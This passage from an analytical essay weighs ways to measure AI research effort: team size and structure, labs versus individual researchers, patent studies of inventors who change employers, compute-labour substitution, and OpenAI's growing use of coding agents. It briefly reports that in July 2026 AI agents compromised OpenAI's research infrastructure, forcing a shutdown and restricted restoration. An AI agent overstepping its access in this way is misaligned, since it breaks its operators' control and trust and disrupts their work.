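Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They found 107 Nobel-winning papers with a negative D and calculated that 106 of them score above zero on the new index. On that index, a paper scores below zero against a single reference only if more than half of its citing papers also cite that reference. This cannot happen when the reference has fewer than half as many citations as the paper. A highly cited paper therefore scores well against most of its references, even if it mainly built on one of them. Large teams collect more citations, so part of the upward slope that Huang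 and Xie found may reflect popularity.

When Lin and colleagues used the original index and compared only papers with equally long reference lists, they again found that multi-author papers were more likely than solo papers to score in the lowest 5%. But that result covers only the low end of the scale, and large teams could produce more work that strongly develops earlier ideas without producing less that overturns them. The direction of team size's effect on disruption is still in doubt, so a forecaster has no good reason to count a year of a small team's work as more or less disruptive than a large team's.

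### One leading mind or several

Two teams of five can work very differently. One may have a single leader and four assistants, while the other has five equals. If most teams had a single leader, a measure could still weight individuals after research shifted to teams, because the leader's weight would stand for the whole group.

Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, tested how common this is with the contribution statements of 89,575 papers in four journals. They sorted the tasks that authors reported into leading ones, such as conceiving, designing, supervising and writing, and supporting ones, such as collecting data and performing experiments. The share of members who lead is the L ratio:

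L = leading members / all members

The proportion of team members who were leaders averaged about 0.4, or two leaders in a typical team of five. That fits neither the idea of a single leader with helpers nor a rule that gives every member an equal share.

Xu and colleagues then trained a model to estimate L for another 16.4 million papers. Flatter teams, with a higher L, more often combined topics that rarely appear together. Their papers received fewer citations in the first ten years and more after twenty. Leaders published more in hierarchical teams, and supporting members published less. Similar differences appeared when the same person moved between flat and hierarchical teams of the same size, so a person's measured productivity may partly reflect their position in the team.

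The model's estimates correlate imperfectly (0.66) with the reported ratios, and Xu and colleagues say that cause and effect remain unclear. For example, a leader with an unusual idea might gather a flat team around it. But team structure has changed over time, so it could be a source of drift. The share of teams in which fewer than half the members lead rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015.

### Weighting teams by size and structure

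All this makes the team a natural unit for explaining results, but it has obvious defects as a unit for adding up effort. If a company merges twenty teams of five into ten teams of ten, the number of teams halves even though the same hundred people are still working. Teams also overlap, since many researchers work on several projects in the same year, and smaller teams nest inside larger ones. Furman and Gaule observe that many academic laboratories resemble small firms, with a director who raises money and spreads equipment and staff over related projects. A forecaster who counted projects would get a different total from one who counted laboratories.

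The best reply is to weight each team by its size and structure, for example like this:

effort of a team = s × nᵃ

Here n is the number of full-time members. Someone who splits a year equally between two teams counts as half a member of each, so overlapping teams don't count anyone twice. Because teams can also be nested, the forecaster has to choose one level, such as the smallest group that produces a result together, and keep to it. The factor s depends on structure and could rise or fall with the L ratio. The exponent a, which describes the effect of team growth, is below 1 if extra members mostly bring meetings, misunderstandings and chances to leave the work to others, and above 1 if they bring skills that the team lacked.

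If a and s both equal 1, the formula gives a headcount. If a is 0.8, a team of ten produces 6.3 units of effort, while two teams of five produce a total of 7.2. If a is 1.2, the team of ten produces more than the two smaller teams, 15.8 units against 13.8. Studies of citations and disruption do not settle which value is right, and the formula leaves out how able the members are and how their abilities combine.

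The exact value may not matter much for a growth rate, though. If s stays fixed, only a change in team size affects it. Teams have grown by 80% in 13 years, if authors per computer science paper are a fair guide. That growth would have lowered the effort per person by about 11% if a is 0.8, or raised it by about 12% if a is 1.2. Either way, the correction is just under one percentage point a year, compared with the 11% annual growth that Davidson assumed for AI research as a whole. The correction would be larger at companies where teams have grown much faster than academic author lists.

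## The case for counting organizations, and whether output follows the person or the firm

Until the early 2000s, universities and companies shared AI research fairly evenly. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson traced the shift toward industry in a 2023 *Science* paper, which Eastwood summarizes in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. By then about 70% of people with new AI doctorates were taking jobs in industry, up from about 20% two decades earlier. Companies built 96% of the largest models, up from 11% in 2010, and held the top score on leading tests 91% of the time, alone or with university partners.

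Those figures mostly end in 2020 or 2021, but the imbalance has lasted. Companies released 87 of the 95 notable models from 2025 listed in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, while universities working alone released one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42. The list is not a census, because Epoch AI picks the models by hand for reasons such as a record score or a large number of citations, but the work is clearly concentrated in a few companies.

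### Who appears on a contributor list

The contributor lists in companies' model reports give a rough idea of how many people it takes to build one system. The Transformer paper had eight authors in 2017, while Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models named more than 3,000. *The Llama 4 Herd* (Adcock, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), on Meta's Llama 4 models, lists contributors alphabetically by first name and has 98 entries from Aaron to Antony alone, though two names appear twice, possibly by mistake. Smaller projects still take dozens of people. *Sona Technical Report* (Udeneev, Krasilnikov and colleagues, 2026) names 34.

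Many contributor lists are alphabetical, so they don't show who did the most. *Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this order, as does *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026), which lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the engineers. A month later, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Knutsen, Prutianova and colleagues, 2026) sorted the contributors to a related model into tiers. It named 20 core contributors, eight of whom led a part of the work, and put Hassabis in a separate group of ten "sponsors". At least nine people are on both Gemma lists, so adding up the names would count them twice.

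Companies also differ over what counts as contributing. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model included data annotators and business and compliance staff. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Lialikova, Taekina and colleagues, 2026) groups people by function, with 17 under data curation and model development, eight under evaluation and analysis, eight under model architecture and three under infrastructure for running the model. The architecture group, whose work is closest to the work that produced the Transformer, makes up less than a quarter of the people under those headings. None of these lists gives the time anyone spent on the project, so a forecaster can't convert them into researcher-years.

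### What a lab keeps when people leave

Eight of the 34 contributors to Sona had left the team by the time the report came out, but the team kept what they had built. This is the main argument for treating the organization as the unit of effort.

A frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, owns much that departing employees cannot take with them, including the software that keeps thousands of chips working on a single training run, the pipelines that gather and clean its data, and the trained models. It also has working routines, such as how staff decide which experiment gets the next available computers. Economists call such things organizational capital, which *The role of human capital* (Liu, Mao and Tian, 2023) defines as a firm's physical assets, structure, culture and access to resources.

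Unpublished results, including failures, belong on the list too. If a lab has tried 200 changes to its training method and found that 190 don't help, a rival with equally good researchers may spend months finding out the same thing. Labs used to share more of this knowledge. According to Stanford HAI, about half of notable models came with open training code in 2020, but 80 of the 95 in 2025 came without it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest models.

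Thompson adds that AI research is hard to split between organizations. In pharmaceuticals, a university can identify a promising drug target at a reasonable cost and leave the clinical trials to a company. But he told Eastwood that anyone who wants to add an ability to a system like ChatGPT has to build on the whole existing model, which the company owns. *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, from the think tank Brookings, traces companies' advantage in AI research to data, computing power and skilled people, and of these only the people can leave for another employer.

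On this view, the same researcher is worth much more inside a leading lab than outside it, so it is a mistake to attach a weight to the person. One reason to doubt this is that some of what looks like organizational capital may be in people's heads. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, studied American startups that lost an employee to an early death. When the employee had joined in the company's first year, employment and revenue were lower for at least ten years. Losing someone who had joined later did only slight, temporary damage. Both groups of companies still had their equipment and files, so the early joiners must have carried something important that nobody had written down or passed on.

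### Following people who change employers

Economists can test whether output belongs to the person or the firm by watching what happens when people move. If an inventor's output stays the same at a new employer, the inventor probably deserves the credit. If it changes, the employers probably deserve some of it. The usual model is a sum:

output of person i at firm j = aᵢ + fⱼ + other factors + chance

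Here aᵢ is a fixed amount that the person brings to any firm, and fⱼ is a fixed amount that the firm adds for everyone who works there.

Suppose Ana files five patents a year at firm A and then three a year at firm B. Her move suggests that A adds two more patents a year than B does. This estimate lets us compare people who have never moved. Ben has always worked at A and files six patents a year, while Carla has always worked at B and files five. Carla would be expected to file seven at A, so her personal effect is one patent a year higher than Ben's, even though he files more. Real studies average over thousands of moves, so one person's lucky year makes little difference.

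The largest study of this kind is by Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues (2021), in *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?*, who used 37 years of American patents. According to NYU Stern, the business school where two of them teach, the data cover more than 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed companies. They estimate that inventors' human capital, meaning the skill and knowledge that people carry with them, is 5 to 10 times as important as firms' capabilities for explaining the variance in inventors' output. (Variance is a measure of how widely the output is spread around its average.)

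Liu and colleagues reached a similar result with 204,678 inventors who worked for 5,722 firms between 1970 and 2003. About 16% of the inventors changed firms, and their moves made it possible to include nearly all the others in the same comparison. Liu and colleagues also asked whether inventors or firms determine what kind of research gets done. They drew a body of existing knowledge from patents filed and cited over the previous five years, and called a patent exploratory if at least 60% of its citations fell outside that body and exploitative if at least 60% fell inside it. The table gives the shares of the variation that their model could explain.

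| Outcome | Inventors | Firms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patents | 53.1% | 8.4% | 6.3 |
| Citations per patent | 62.2% | 7.2% | 8.6 |
| Share of exploitative patents | 55.5% | 38.5% | 1.4 |
| Share of exploratory patents | 49.8% | 37.6% | 1.3 |

How much inventors produce seems to depend far more on the person than on the employer, while the direction of their work depends on both. Liu and colleagues suggest that firms influence direction more than output because coworkers and managers help decide which ideas are worth pursuing. They found some support for this in states where courts had made it harder for employees who knew trade secrets to join another firm. After those rulings, the inventors' share of the explained variation in the kind of research fell below the firms' share. The split between inventors and firms did not clearly change for patent counts or citations.

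These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to weight individuals, because the weighted sum of researcher-years assumes that skill is portable. They also hold up fairly well. Liu and colleagues gave every co-inventor full credit for a patent, but the results were similar when they split the credit equally or looked only at people who had invented alone. Their main calculation adjusts for each firm's size and research spending. Doing so could hide part of what firms contribute, but the pattern remained without such adjustments.

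A harder problem is that people choose where to move. If inventors went only to firms that suited them, their output would hold up after a move and the firm would appear not to matter. Liu and colleagues tested for this by giving each pairing of inventor and firm its own effect, which explained very little more than the model without those effects. This result is reassuring, but it covers only the moves people made.

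### Stars who move and partners who die

Studies of other knowledge workers give less support to the idea that skill moves with the person. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, followed star security analysts, who research companies for investors. According to an earlier version by Groysberg and Nanda, the analysts worked at investment banks between 1988 and 1996. Stars who changed employers did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was sharpest for those who went to weaker firms and for those who went alone. Stars who moved between comparable firms did worse for only two years, and those who joined a better firm or brought teammates along had no significant decline.

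If banks tend to poach analysts after an exceptionally good run, some decline after the move is expected. But fading luck should hurt analysts who move with teammates as much as those who move alone, and those who moved with teammates declined less. At least part of a star's performance must therefore have come from the firm or from colleagues.

A person who changes jobs usually loses both an employer and collaborators, which makes it hard to separate their effects. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) avoids this problem by applying the method of Azoulay and colleagues to 4,714 American inventors who died at 60 or younger. Their surviving co-inventors kept their own skills and in many cases their employers, and lost only a partner. Eight years later, the survivors were earning about 4% less than the control group, and their citation-weighted patent output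 was about 15% lower.

The people who died were mostly ordinary inventors, not stars. Jaravel and colleagues checked coworkers who had never patented with them and found that the deaths did not disrupt whole firms enough to explain the loss. Most of the loss was in joint inventions that could no longer happen, and it was larger for co-inventors who had worked closely with the person who died. The value of a partnership also seemed to grow with each joint project. So part of an inventor's productivity belongs to a particular working relationship rather than to the person or the firm.

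The sum aᵢ + fⱼ has no term for what particular partners add by working together. If two partners separate because one changes jobs, the drop in output looks like the loss of the old firm's contribution. If they move together and do well, their success looks like personal skill. Bankruptcies illustrate this because they destroy the firm and leave the people. Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that American inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. Inventors who moved to a new firm together became more productive.

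There is also evidence that an employer can make up for a lost partner. Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022) studied 845 unexpected deaths among inventors in Germany in *Filling the Gap*. The surviving partners became somewhat less productive overall, but those who shared an employer with the dead inventor did not. They were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. Poege and colleagues argue that these inventors could ask for more resources and better conditions because the employer needed someone to carry on the work. A company that can make up for a loss in this way has some capacity that outlasts its members, although it still depends on having suitable people to promote.

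### Why a share of variance is not a share of output

The ratio of 5 or 10 to 1 describes how much inventors and firms each account for the differences between people. It doesn't show that inventors are responsible for most of what gets invented and firms for very little, because something that everyone has can contribute to invention without accounting for any of those differences.

In a hypothetical case, four researchers have talent levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Two work at one lab and two at another, and both labs have equipment that multiplies a researcher's output by ten, so the four produce 10, 20, 30 and 40 units. Talent explains all the variance in output, leaving none for the choice of lab to explain. Yet if both labs lost their equipment, total output would fall from 100 units to 10. Comparing the researchers' output doesn't reveal the labs' indispensable contribution because both labs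 supply it equally.

The patent studies have this weakness because they only compare people who work for firms, so they don't show what the same inventors would have achieved on their own. A study of moves among the leading AI labs would have the same problem, because every frontier lab has large numbers of advanced chips. Moves between labs and universities would be more revealing. In 2021, the average industry model was 29 times as large as the average academic one, so a researcher who went back to a university would have lost access to work on that scale.

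The same thing happens over time, which matters more for a forecast. Liu and colleagues adjusted for each year separately, which absorbs anything that raises output everywhere at once. If equipment at every lab became ten times better between 2020 and 2025, a calculation like theirs would attribute the resulting gain in output to the years themselves. But a forecaster wants to know how such gains add up over time.

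Comparing individuals also overstates how much talent matters for whole organizations. Suppose talent varies between researchers with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 100 points, and firm effects vary with a standard deviation of 40. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so talent has 6.25 times the variance of firm effects (100²/40²), close to the ratio Liu and colleagues found. If each firm hires 1,000 researchers at random, strong and weak researchers largely cancel out, and the standard deviation of average talent between firms is only 100/√1000, or about 3 points. Firm effects still have a standard deviation of 40 points, so they have 160 times the variance of average talent.

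Real labs don't hire at random. If the best lab attracts the best people, average talent will differ by far more than 3 points. But the direction of the change is right, and it may help explain why a recent study of firms appears to contradict the studies of inventors. *Decomposing the Drivers of Innovation Performance* (2026), published in the *Journal of Management Studies*, breaks down the differences in innovation between firms by source. Averaged over four measures, the business unit accounted for 32.6% of these differences, star inventors for 11.5%, the parent corporation for 5.5% and the technology area for 1.9%.

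Business units therefore mattered nearly three times as much as stars. This only partly supports counting organizations, because a business unit consists partly of people, including all the inventors who aren't stars. Still, a measure of AI effort has to add up the output of whole labs, so the comparison between firms is more relevant than the one between inventors.

### What moves between AI labs can show

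Researchers change labs often enough that it might be possible to repeat these studies for AI. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the Transformer paper, left Google in 2021 to found a startup and came back in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on AlexNet, left OpenAI in 2024 to start his own company. In 2025 Meta hired a group of researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals, some with very large pay packages.

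Such moves are weak evidence of how much of a researcher's output is portable. Frontier labs publish few of their results, and an alphabetical list of contributors does not show what a new arrival added. A prominent researcher who changes labs also tends to get a new team, budget and supply of computers at the same time, so there is no way to tell which change affected the researcher's output. The few moves that reach the news are also far from typical. The patent studies covered tens of thousands of people who moved, most of whom were not well known.

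Anthropic and xAI give a rough idea of how long it takes to rebuild what an organization knows. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with researchers from several established labs. In 2025 the two companies ranked fourth and fifth by number of notable models, with seven and five. A few years, experienced people and a great deal of money were evidently enough for them to catch up, so the older labs' infrastructure and experience were not impossible to copy. Nobody can say whether the people or the money mattered more, and startups that had both and failed get much less attention.

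Anthropic's founders also left as a group. The star analysts who took teammates with them kept up their performance, and so did the inventors who stayed together after a bankruptcy. Anthropic's success is therefore weak evidence that any one of its founders would have done equally well alone.

When researchers change employers, the field's total output can change, which a fixed weight for each person cannot account for. Someone who knows that 190 of those 200 training changes failed can save a new employer months of work, while the old employer still has its records. The two labs together are then more productive than before, although no one has become more talented or joined the field.

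### A count of labs needs a measure of size

A bare count of organizations ignores their size, just as a bare count of teams does. Suppose 12 labs exist today and 60 lab-years of work have been done so far. The next year would raise the total by 20%, or about 18 of Davidson's 1% trials, whether the labs employed 100 people each or 10,000. Mergers also distort the count. When Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind in 2023, the number of labs fell by one.

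The number of models a lab releases is no better as a measure of its size. In 2025 Alibaba released 11 notable models and Anthropic released seven, a difference that mostly reflects how the two companies choose to publish their work. Fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024, so by this measure AI effort shrank, even though the world's computing capacity for AI was growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to Stanford HAI.

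A better approach is to multiply each organization's size by a factor for how productive it is:

E = Σ fⱼ × Sⱼ

where Sⱼ is the size of organization j and fⱼ is its productivity for a given size. If size means the number of researchers, this is the weighted sum of researcher-years again, with one weight for each employer instead of one for each person.

Weighting researchers by employer would change the growth rate only if researchers moved towards more productive employers, and in AI they have. The share of new doctorates going to industry is a rough guide to where researchers work. If a year in industry is worth three years at a university, the average weight is 1.4 when 20% of researchers are in industry (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) and 2.4 when 70% are. Spread over 20 years, that rise adds about 2.7 percentage points a year to the growth of effort, a substantial correction to a headcount growing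 at 11%. But the factor of three is a guess, and patent studies can't be used to estimate the true number because they leave out people who work outside firms.

A productivity factor for each lab, fⱼ, also has to account for everything the lab owns, and much of that changes from year to year. If two labs each have 1,000 researchers but one has ten times as many chips, they are the same size by headcount. fⱼ then includes the effect of the extra chips, which looks like an unexplained quality of the organization even though anyone with access to the lab's accounts could count the chips.

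## The case for measuring engineering capacity, including compute and AI agents

The obvious way to account for a lab's chips is to count them along with its people. In AI research, someone builds a change to a model or its training, runs it on many chips, and analyses the results to see whether it helped. Supporters of engineering capacity as a unit argue that a lab is limited by how many good experiments it can take through all three steps, so a forecaster should measure that ability, whether people or machines supply it.

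Suppose a lab's staff can build 100 experiments a week and analyse 80, but its chips can run only 60, so the lab completes 60. Hiring more people to build experiments doesn't change that total, while 10% more compute raises it to 66. Doubling the chips raises it to 80, the most the staff can analyse. A headcount would show growth only from the hiring, which doesn't increase the number of completed experiments.

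In a similar case in July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks such as writing and testing code, had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the software service in which its models trained and later restored it with tight restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how agents are changing its research, the compute going into reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) fell sharply while teams adapted. Part of the fall was due to a deliberate two-week pause. The company had the same researchers and chips as before, so a headcount or hardware inventory would not have shown the fall.

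Compute is also easy to move between projects. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the compute allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2% within a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, though the replacement work may have been less valuable. This flexibility makes compute easier to add up than specialists, who can't switch fields in a week.

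### Where the money goes

AI companies' spending suggests how much a headcount leaves out. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, has published spending breakdowns for three companies. Companies use R&D compute for experiments, data generation and training, and inference compute to run finished models for customers. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
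|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (including other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | included above | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their finances when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic are less certain because they come from press reports of the company's projections in December 2025, and Epoch AI worked out the inference cost from a reported profit margin.

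Anthropic spent about 1.4 times as much on R&D compute as on staff and all other costs combined. R&D compute cost three times as much as staff at MiniMax and two and a half times as much at Z.ai. The staff figures include people in sales, law and administration, so the gap between R&D compute and research pay is even wider.

Most of this compute goes into finding out what works. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs, the ones that produce released models, made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that were never released. The estimates are rough, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without one family of video models whose training cost is especially uncertain. Experiments also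 leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of calculations than of spending.

These shares create a problem for one of Davidson's definitions of a trial, a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop a single system. If forecasters measure that amount by the final training run, as is common, they leave out about nine-tenths of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. They would still get the right growth rate if the final run's share stayed constant, but data on three companies for roughly one year each are not enough to tell whether it does.

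### Dividing research spending by a wage

The simplest way to put people and chips into one total is the method that Bloom and colleagues used for research in general:

effective researchers = research spending / wage of a skilled worker

For an AI lab, compute spending counts toward the total in the same way as salaries. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year (an invented round figure), Anthropic's $4.1 billion of R&D compute counts as 8,200 effective researchers. Its staff and other costs would add fewer than 5,800, because not all of that money went on research. Compute would therefore make up at least 59% of the lab's measured effort. Changing the assumed cost of a researcher would not affect this share, because it would scale both numbers equally.

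There is an economic argument for converting compute into an equivalent number of researchers. If another million dollars of compute would bring more progress than another million dollars of salaries, a sensible lab would move money from salaries to compute until an extra dollar was equally useful in either. At that point, a dollar is a fair common unit for small changes in either. The method also needs only two numbers, and both are available for many industries and decades.

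The weakness of converting compute spending into an equivalent number of researchers is that the prices of compute and labour move in different directions. At $500,000 per researcher, a lab that spends $50 million on 100 researchers and $50 million on compute has 200 effective researchers. If the price of compute halves, the same budget buys twice as much compute and the lab can run more experiments, but the total is still 200.

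A rise in pay causes a different error. Suppose rivals bid a researcher's pay up to $1 million while the lab keeps the same people and chips. The lab now spends $150 million, and dividing that by the new wage gives 150 effective researchers, a drop of a quarter. Bloom and colleagues instead divide by the earnings of graduates in general, which a bidding war in one industry barely affects. By that measure the lab's effort appears to rise by half, which is also wrong unless the higher pay reflects better researchers.

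One fix is to divide salaries by a wage and compute spending by the price of a fixed amount of computation. The forecaster then needs a rule for combining the resulting quantities of labour and compute.

### Combining labour and compute in a production function

Economists call such a rule a production function. The usual choice here has a constant elasticity of substitution, meaning that the ease of replacing one input with the other stays the same whatever the mix. With equal shares it is

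E = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

E is research output, L is labour and C is compute, each measured relative to its starting amount, so all three begin at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a lab that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher.

Now suppose the lab doubles its labour and keeps its compute fixed. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, ρ is 1 and the formula is an ordinary average of 2 and 1, so output rises to 1.5 times its original level. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C, and output rises to 1.41 times. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is the inverse of the average of 1/2 and 1. That average is 0.75, so output rises to 1.33 times. If the lab needs labour and compute in fixed proportions,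 output does not rise, because the extra people have no compute to work with.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1.5 | 5.5 | 500.5 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 31.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If labour only doubles, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute makes little difference unless it is close to zero. It matters a great deal when labour grows much faster than compute, as it would if AI agents could do researchers' work. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour can at most double output, because the fixed supply of compute limits it.

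Equal shares are a simplifying assumption. In Anthropic's figures, labour accounts for at most 41% of research spending. With a 41% share and an elasticity of substitution of 1, doubling labour multiplies output by 1.33 instead of 1.41.

### Two estimates from the same labs

In a 2025 paper, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how the labs' mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to pay. Their baseline estimate was about 2.6, which would make compute and labour good substitutes. A second version gave a figure close to zero, which would mean that labs need them in nearly fixed proportions.

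The baseline version counts raw computing power, while the second counts experiments near the frontier by dividing a lab's compute by the amount needed to train a leading model. The second version assumes that tests on small models provide little information about large ones.

The same lab behavior can imply different elasticities depending on whether the input is measured as compute or as frontier-scale experiments. As an invented example, suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, and labs respond by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. A tenfold fall in the price of compute has led to a hundredfold rise in its use, which implies an elasticity of 2. But suppose leading models have also become 100 times as large. A frontier-scale experiment then costs ten times as much relative to pay, yet each researcher still gets the same number of them, so the implied elasticity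 is zero.

Which version is more accurate depends on how well small experiments predict results at full scale. Labs clearly learn something from small runs, or they would not pay for them. But some problems appear only in large models, so the right unit probably lies between the two. The sample is also small, at four companies. The labs may have bought more compute because investors gave them more money or because they expected larger models to sell, but the method would attribute those purchases to cheaper chips.

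METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Globaia reports that METR judged Anthropic to be improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup in October 2026, mainly by helping researchers, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

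If METR is right, additional machine labour sped up research without a matching acceleration in compute. This is evidence against research needing labour and compute in fixed proportions with compute as the bottleneck, since extra labour would then have been useless. It doesn't establish the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, because agents that catch a bug before a run begins save both, and because the estimate concerns training compute, which is only part of what a lab uses for research.

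### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

AI agents make labour harder to count because they do work that people used to do and their number can change within minutes. In its September 2026 report, OpenAI measures their use by time and by money.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by a coding agent. Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. At that point, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

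OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a "researcher," including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the work. The figures also leave out some agent use. OpenAI cautions that the overall pace of progress probably won't match the figures, because research has many possible bottlenecks and people spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate as agents take over the rest. It names compute as another limit, which may tighten as others ease.

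In October 2026, Emberson fitted a curve whose growth rate can change at certain dates, and found that the dollar value of OpenAI researchers' agent use had recently been doubling about once a month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). At that rate, use grows about 4,000-fold in a year. A researcher who used $600 worth a day in August 2026 would be using about $2.5 million worth a day by the next August, so the growth must slow down soon. A forecaster who included agents at face value in a measure of effort would get a growth rate that depended almost entirely on which few months the data covered.

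### Why an agent-workday is not a researcher-day

As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, added up over agents that run side by side and the helpers they launch. This is not equivalent to three extra colleagues per person, because running time doesn't measure how much work gets done. An agent that spends the night watching a training run adds a full agent-workday, as does one that spends eight hours on a wrong approach. Running time can also understate an agent's contribution, because an agent may write in ten minutes a program that would take a person all day.

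Agents still need supervision. In the six months before the report, more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced was high-level planning. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites OpenAI figures from November in which agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) sums up the result of a new test of whether AI can automate AI research as "not yet".

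An agent-workday may accomplish more than a researcher-day on one task and nothing on another. This ratio also changes as models improve. For example, OpenAI's agents succeeded at researchers' tasks more often in July than in January.

Measuring agent use by cost gives a different result from measuring it by time. If a researcher costs $2,000 a day, or roughly $500,000 a year, the median researcher at OpenAI uses agents worth 0.3 of a researcher-day, and the one at the 90th percentile uses agents worth 3.5 researcher-days. An advantage of measuring cost is that the spending reflects someone's decision that the work was worth the computing power. But OpenAI's own cost is probably lower than what customers pay, and the amount of machine work a dollar buys changes from year to year.

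How quickly the price of a fixed amount of AI work changes depends on how that work is defined. Roodman (2026) finds in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built price indices from more than 21,000 posted prices. In 2025 and 2026, the price of the same model fell by about 10% a year, and the price adjusted for quality fell by about 52%. The price of a completed task had stopped falling because newer models generate much more text while they work through a problem.

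If a lab's spending on agents doubled over a year, its real use of them rose 26-fold by Roodman's measure and 2.2-fold, 4.2-fold or twofold by Zhu's three measures. The price per completed task is probably closest to what we need to measure effort if the tasks stay equally hard, but labs give agents harder tasks as soon as the agents can handle them.

A count of the agents that could run is even less stable. Stewart reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models, supplying as many working hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. On cheaper models, the same chips could run nearly two billion. The count also rises as chips get better at running agents. Over one year, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

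Counting AI agents can also lead to double counting in two ways. Agents run on chips, so a forecaster who adds agents to L has to subtract those chips from C. In the research equation that Davidson borrowed from Jones, the exponent φ already accounts for better technology making researchers more productive, so a forecaster who counts AI tools as part of the research workforce also has to lower φ.

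### Agents as a new source of skew

At OpenAI, agent use by the researcher at the 90th percentile is nearly 12 times the median. Udinmwen reports that in November the heaviest use had reached $23,000 a day. Two equally able researchers can now differ greatly in output because one directs a dozen agents and the other uses one or two.

Some of that gap reflects different jobs, since OpenAI's figures mix people who run experiments with people who manage them. Heavy use also doesn't prove high output. The best clue about output comes from Epoch AI's study of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained more than 24 hours of such work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimate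 as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

Weighting individuals by skill assumes that skill is portable and that its distribution is stable. Agents undermine both assumptions. An agent budget belongs to the employer, so a researcher who changes jobs can't take it along. Agent use also rose from a modest level at the start of 2026 to $600 a day for the median researcher by August, a large and sudden change that weights estimated from papers or patents of the 1990s cannot capture.

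Agents could in principle reduce skew instead, by helping weak programmers more than strong ones. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether coding or judgement was limiting people's output. Either way, it makes more sense to record agents as a separate input than to include them in the weight given to the person who launched them.

### What labs would have to report

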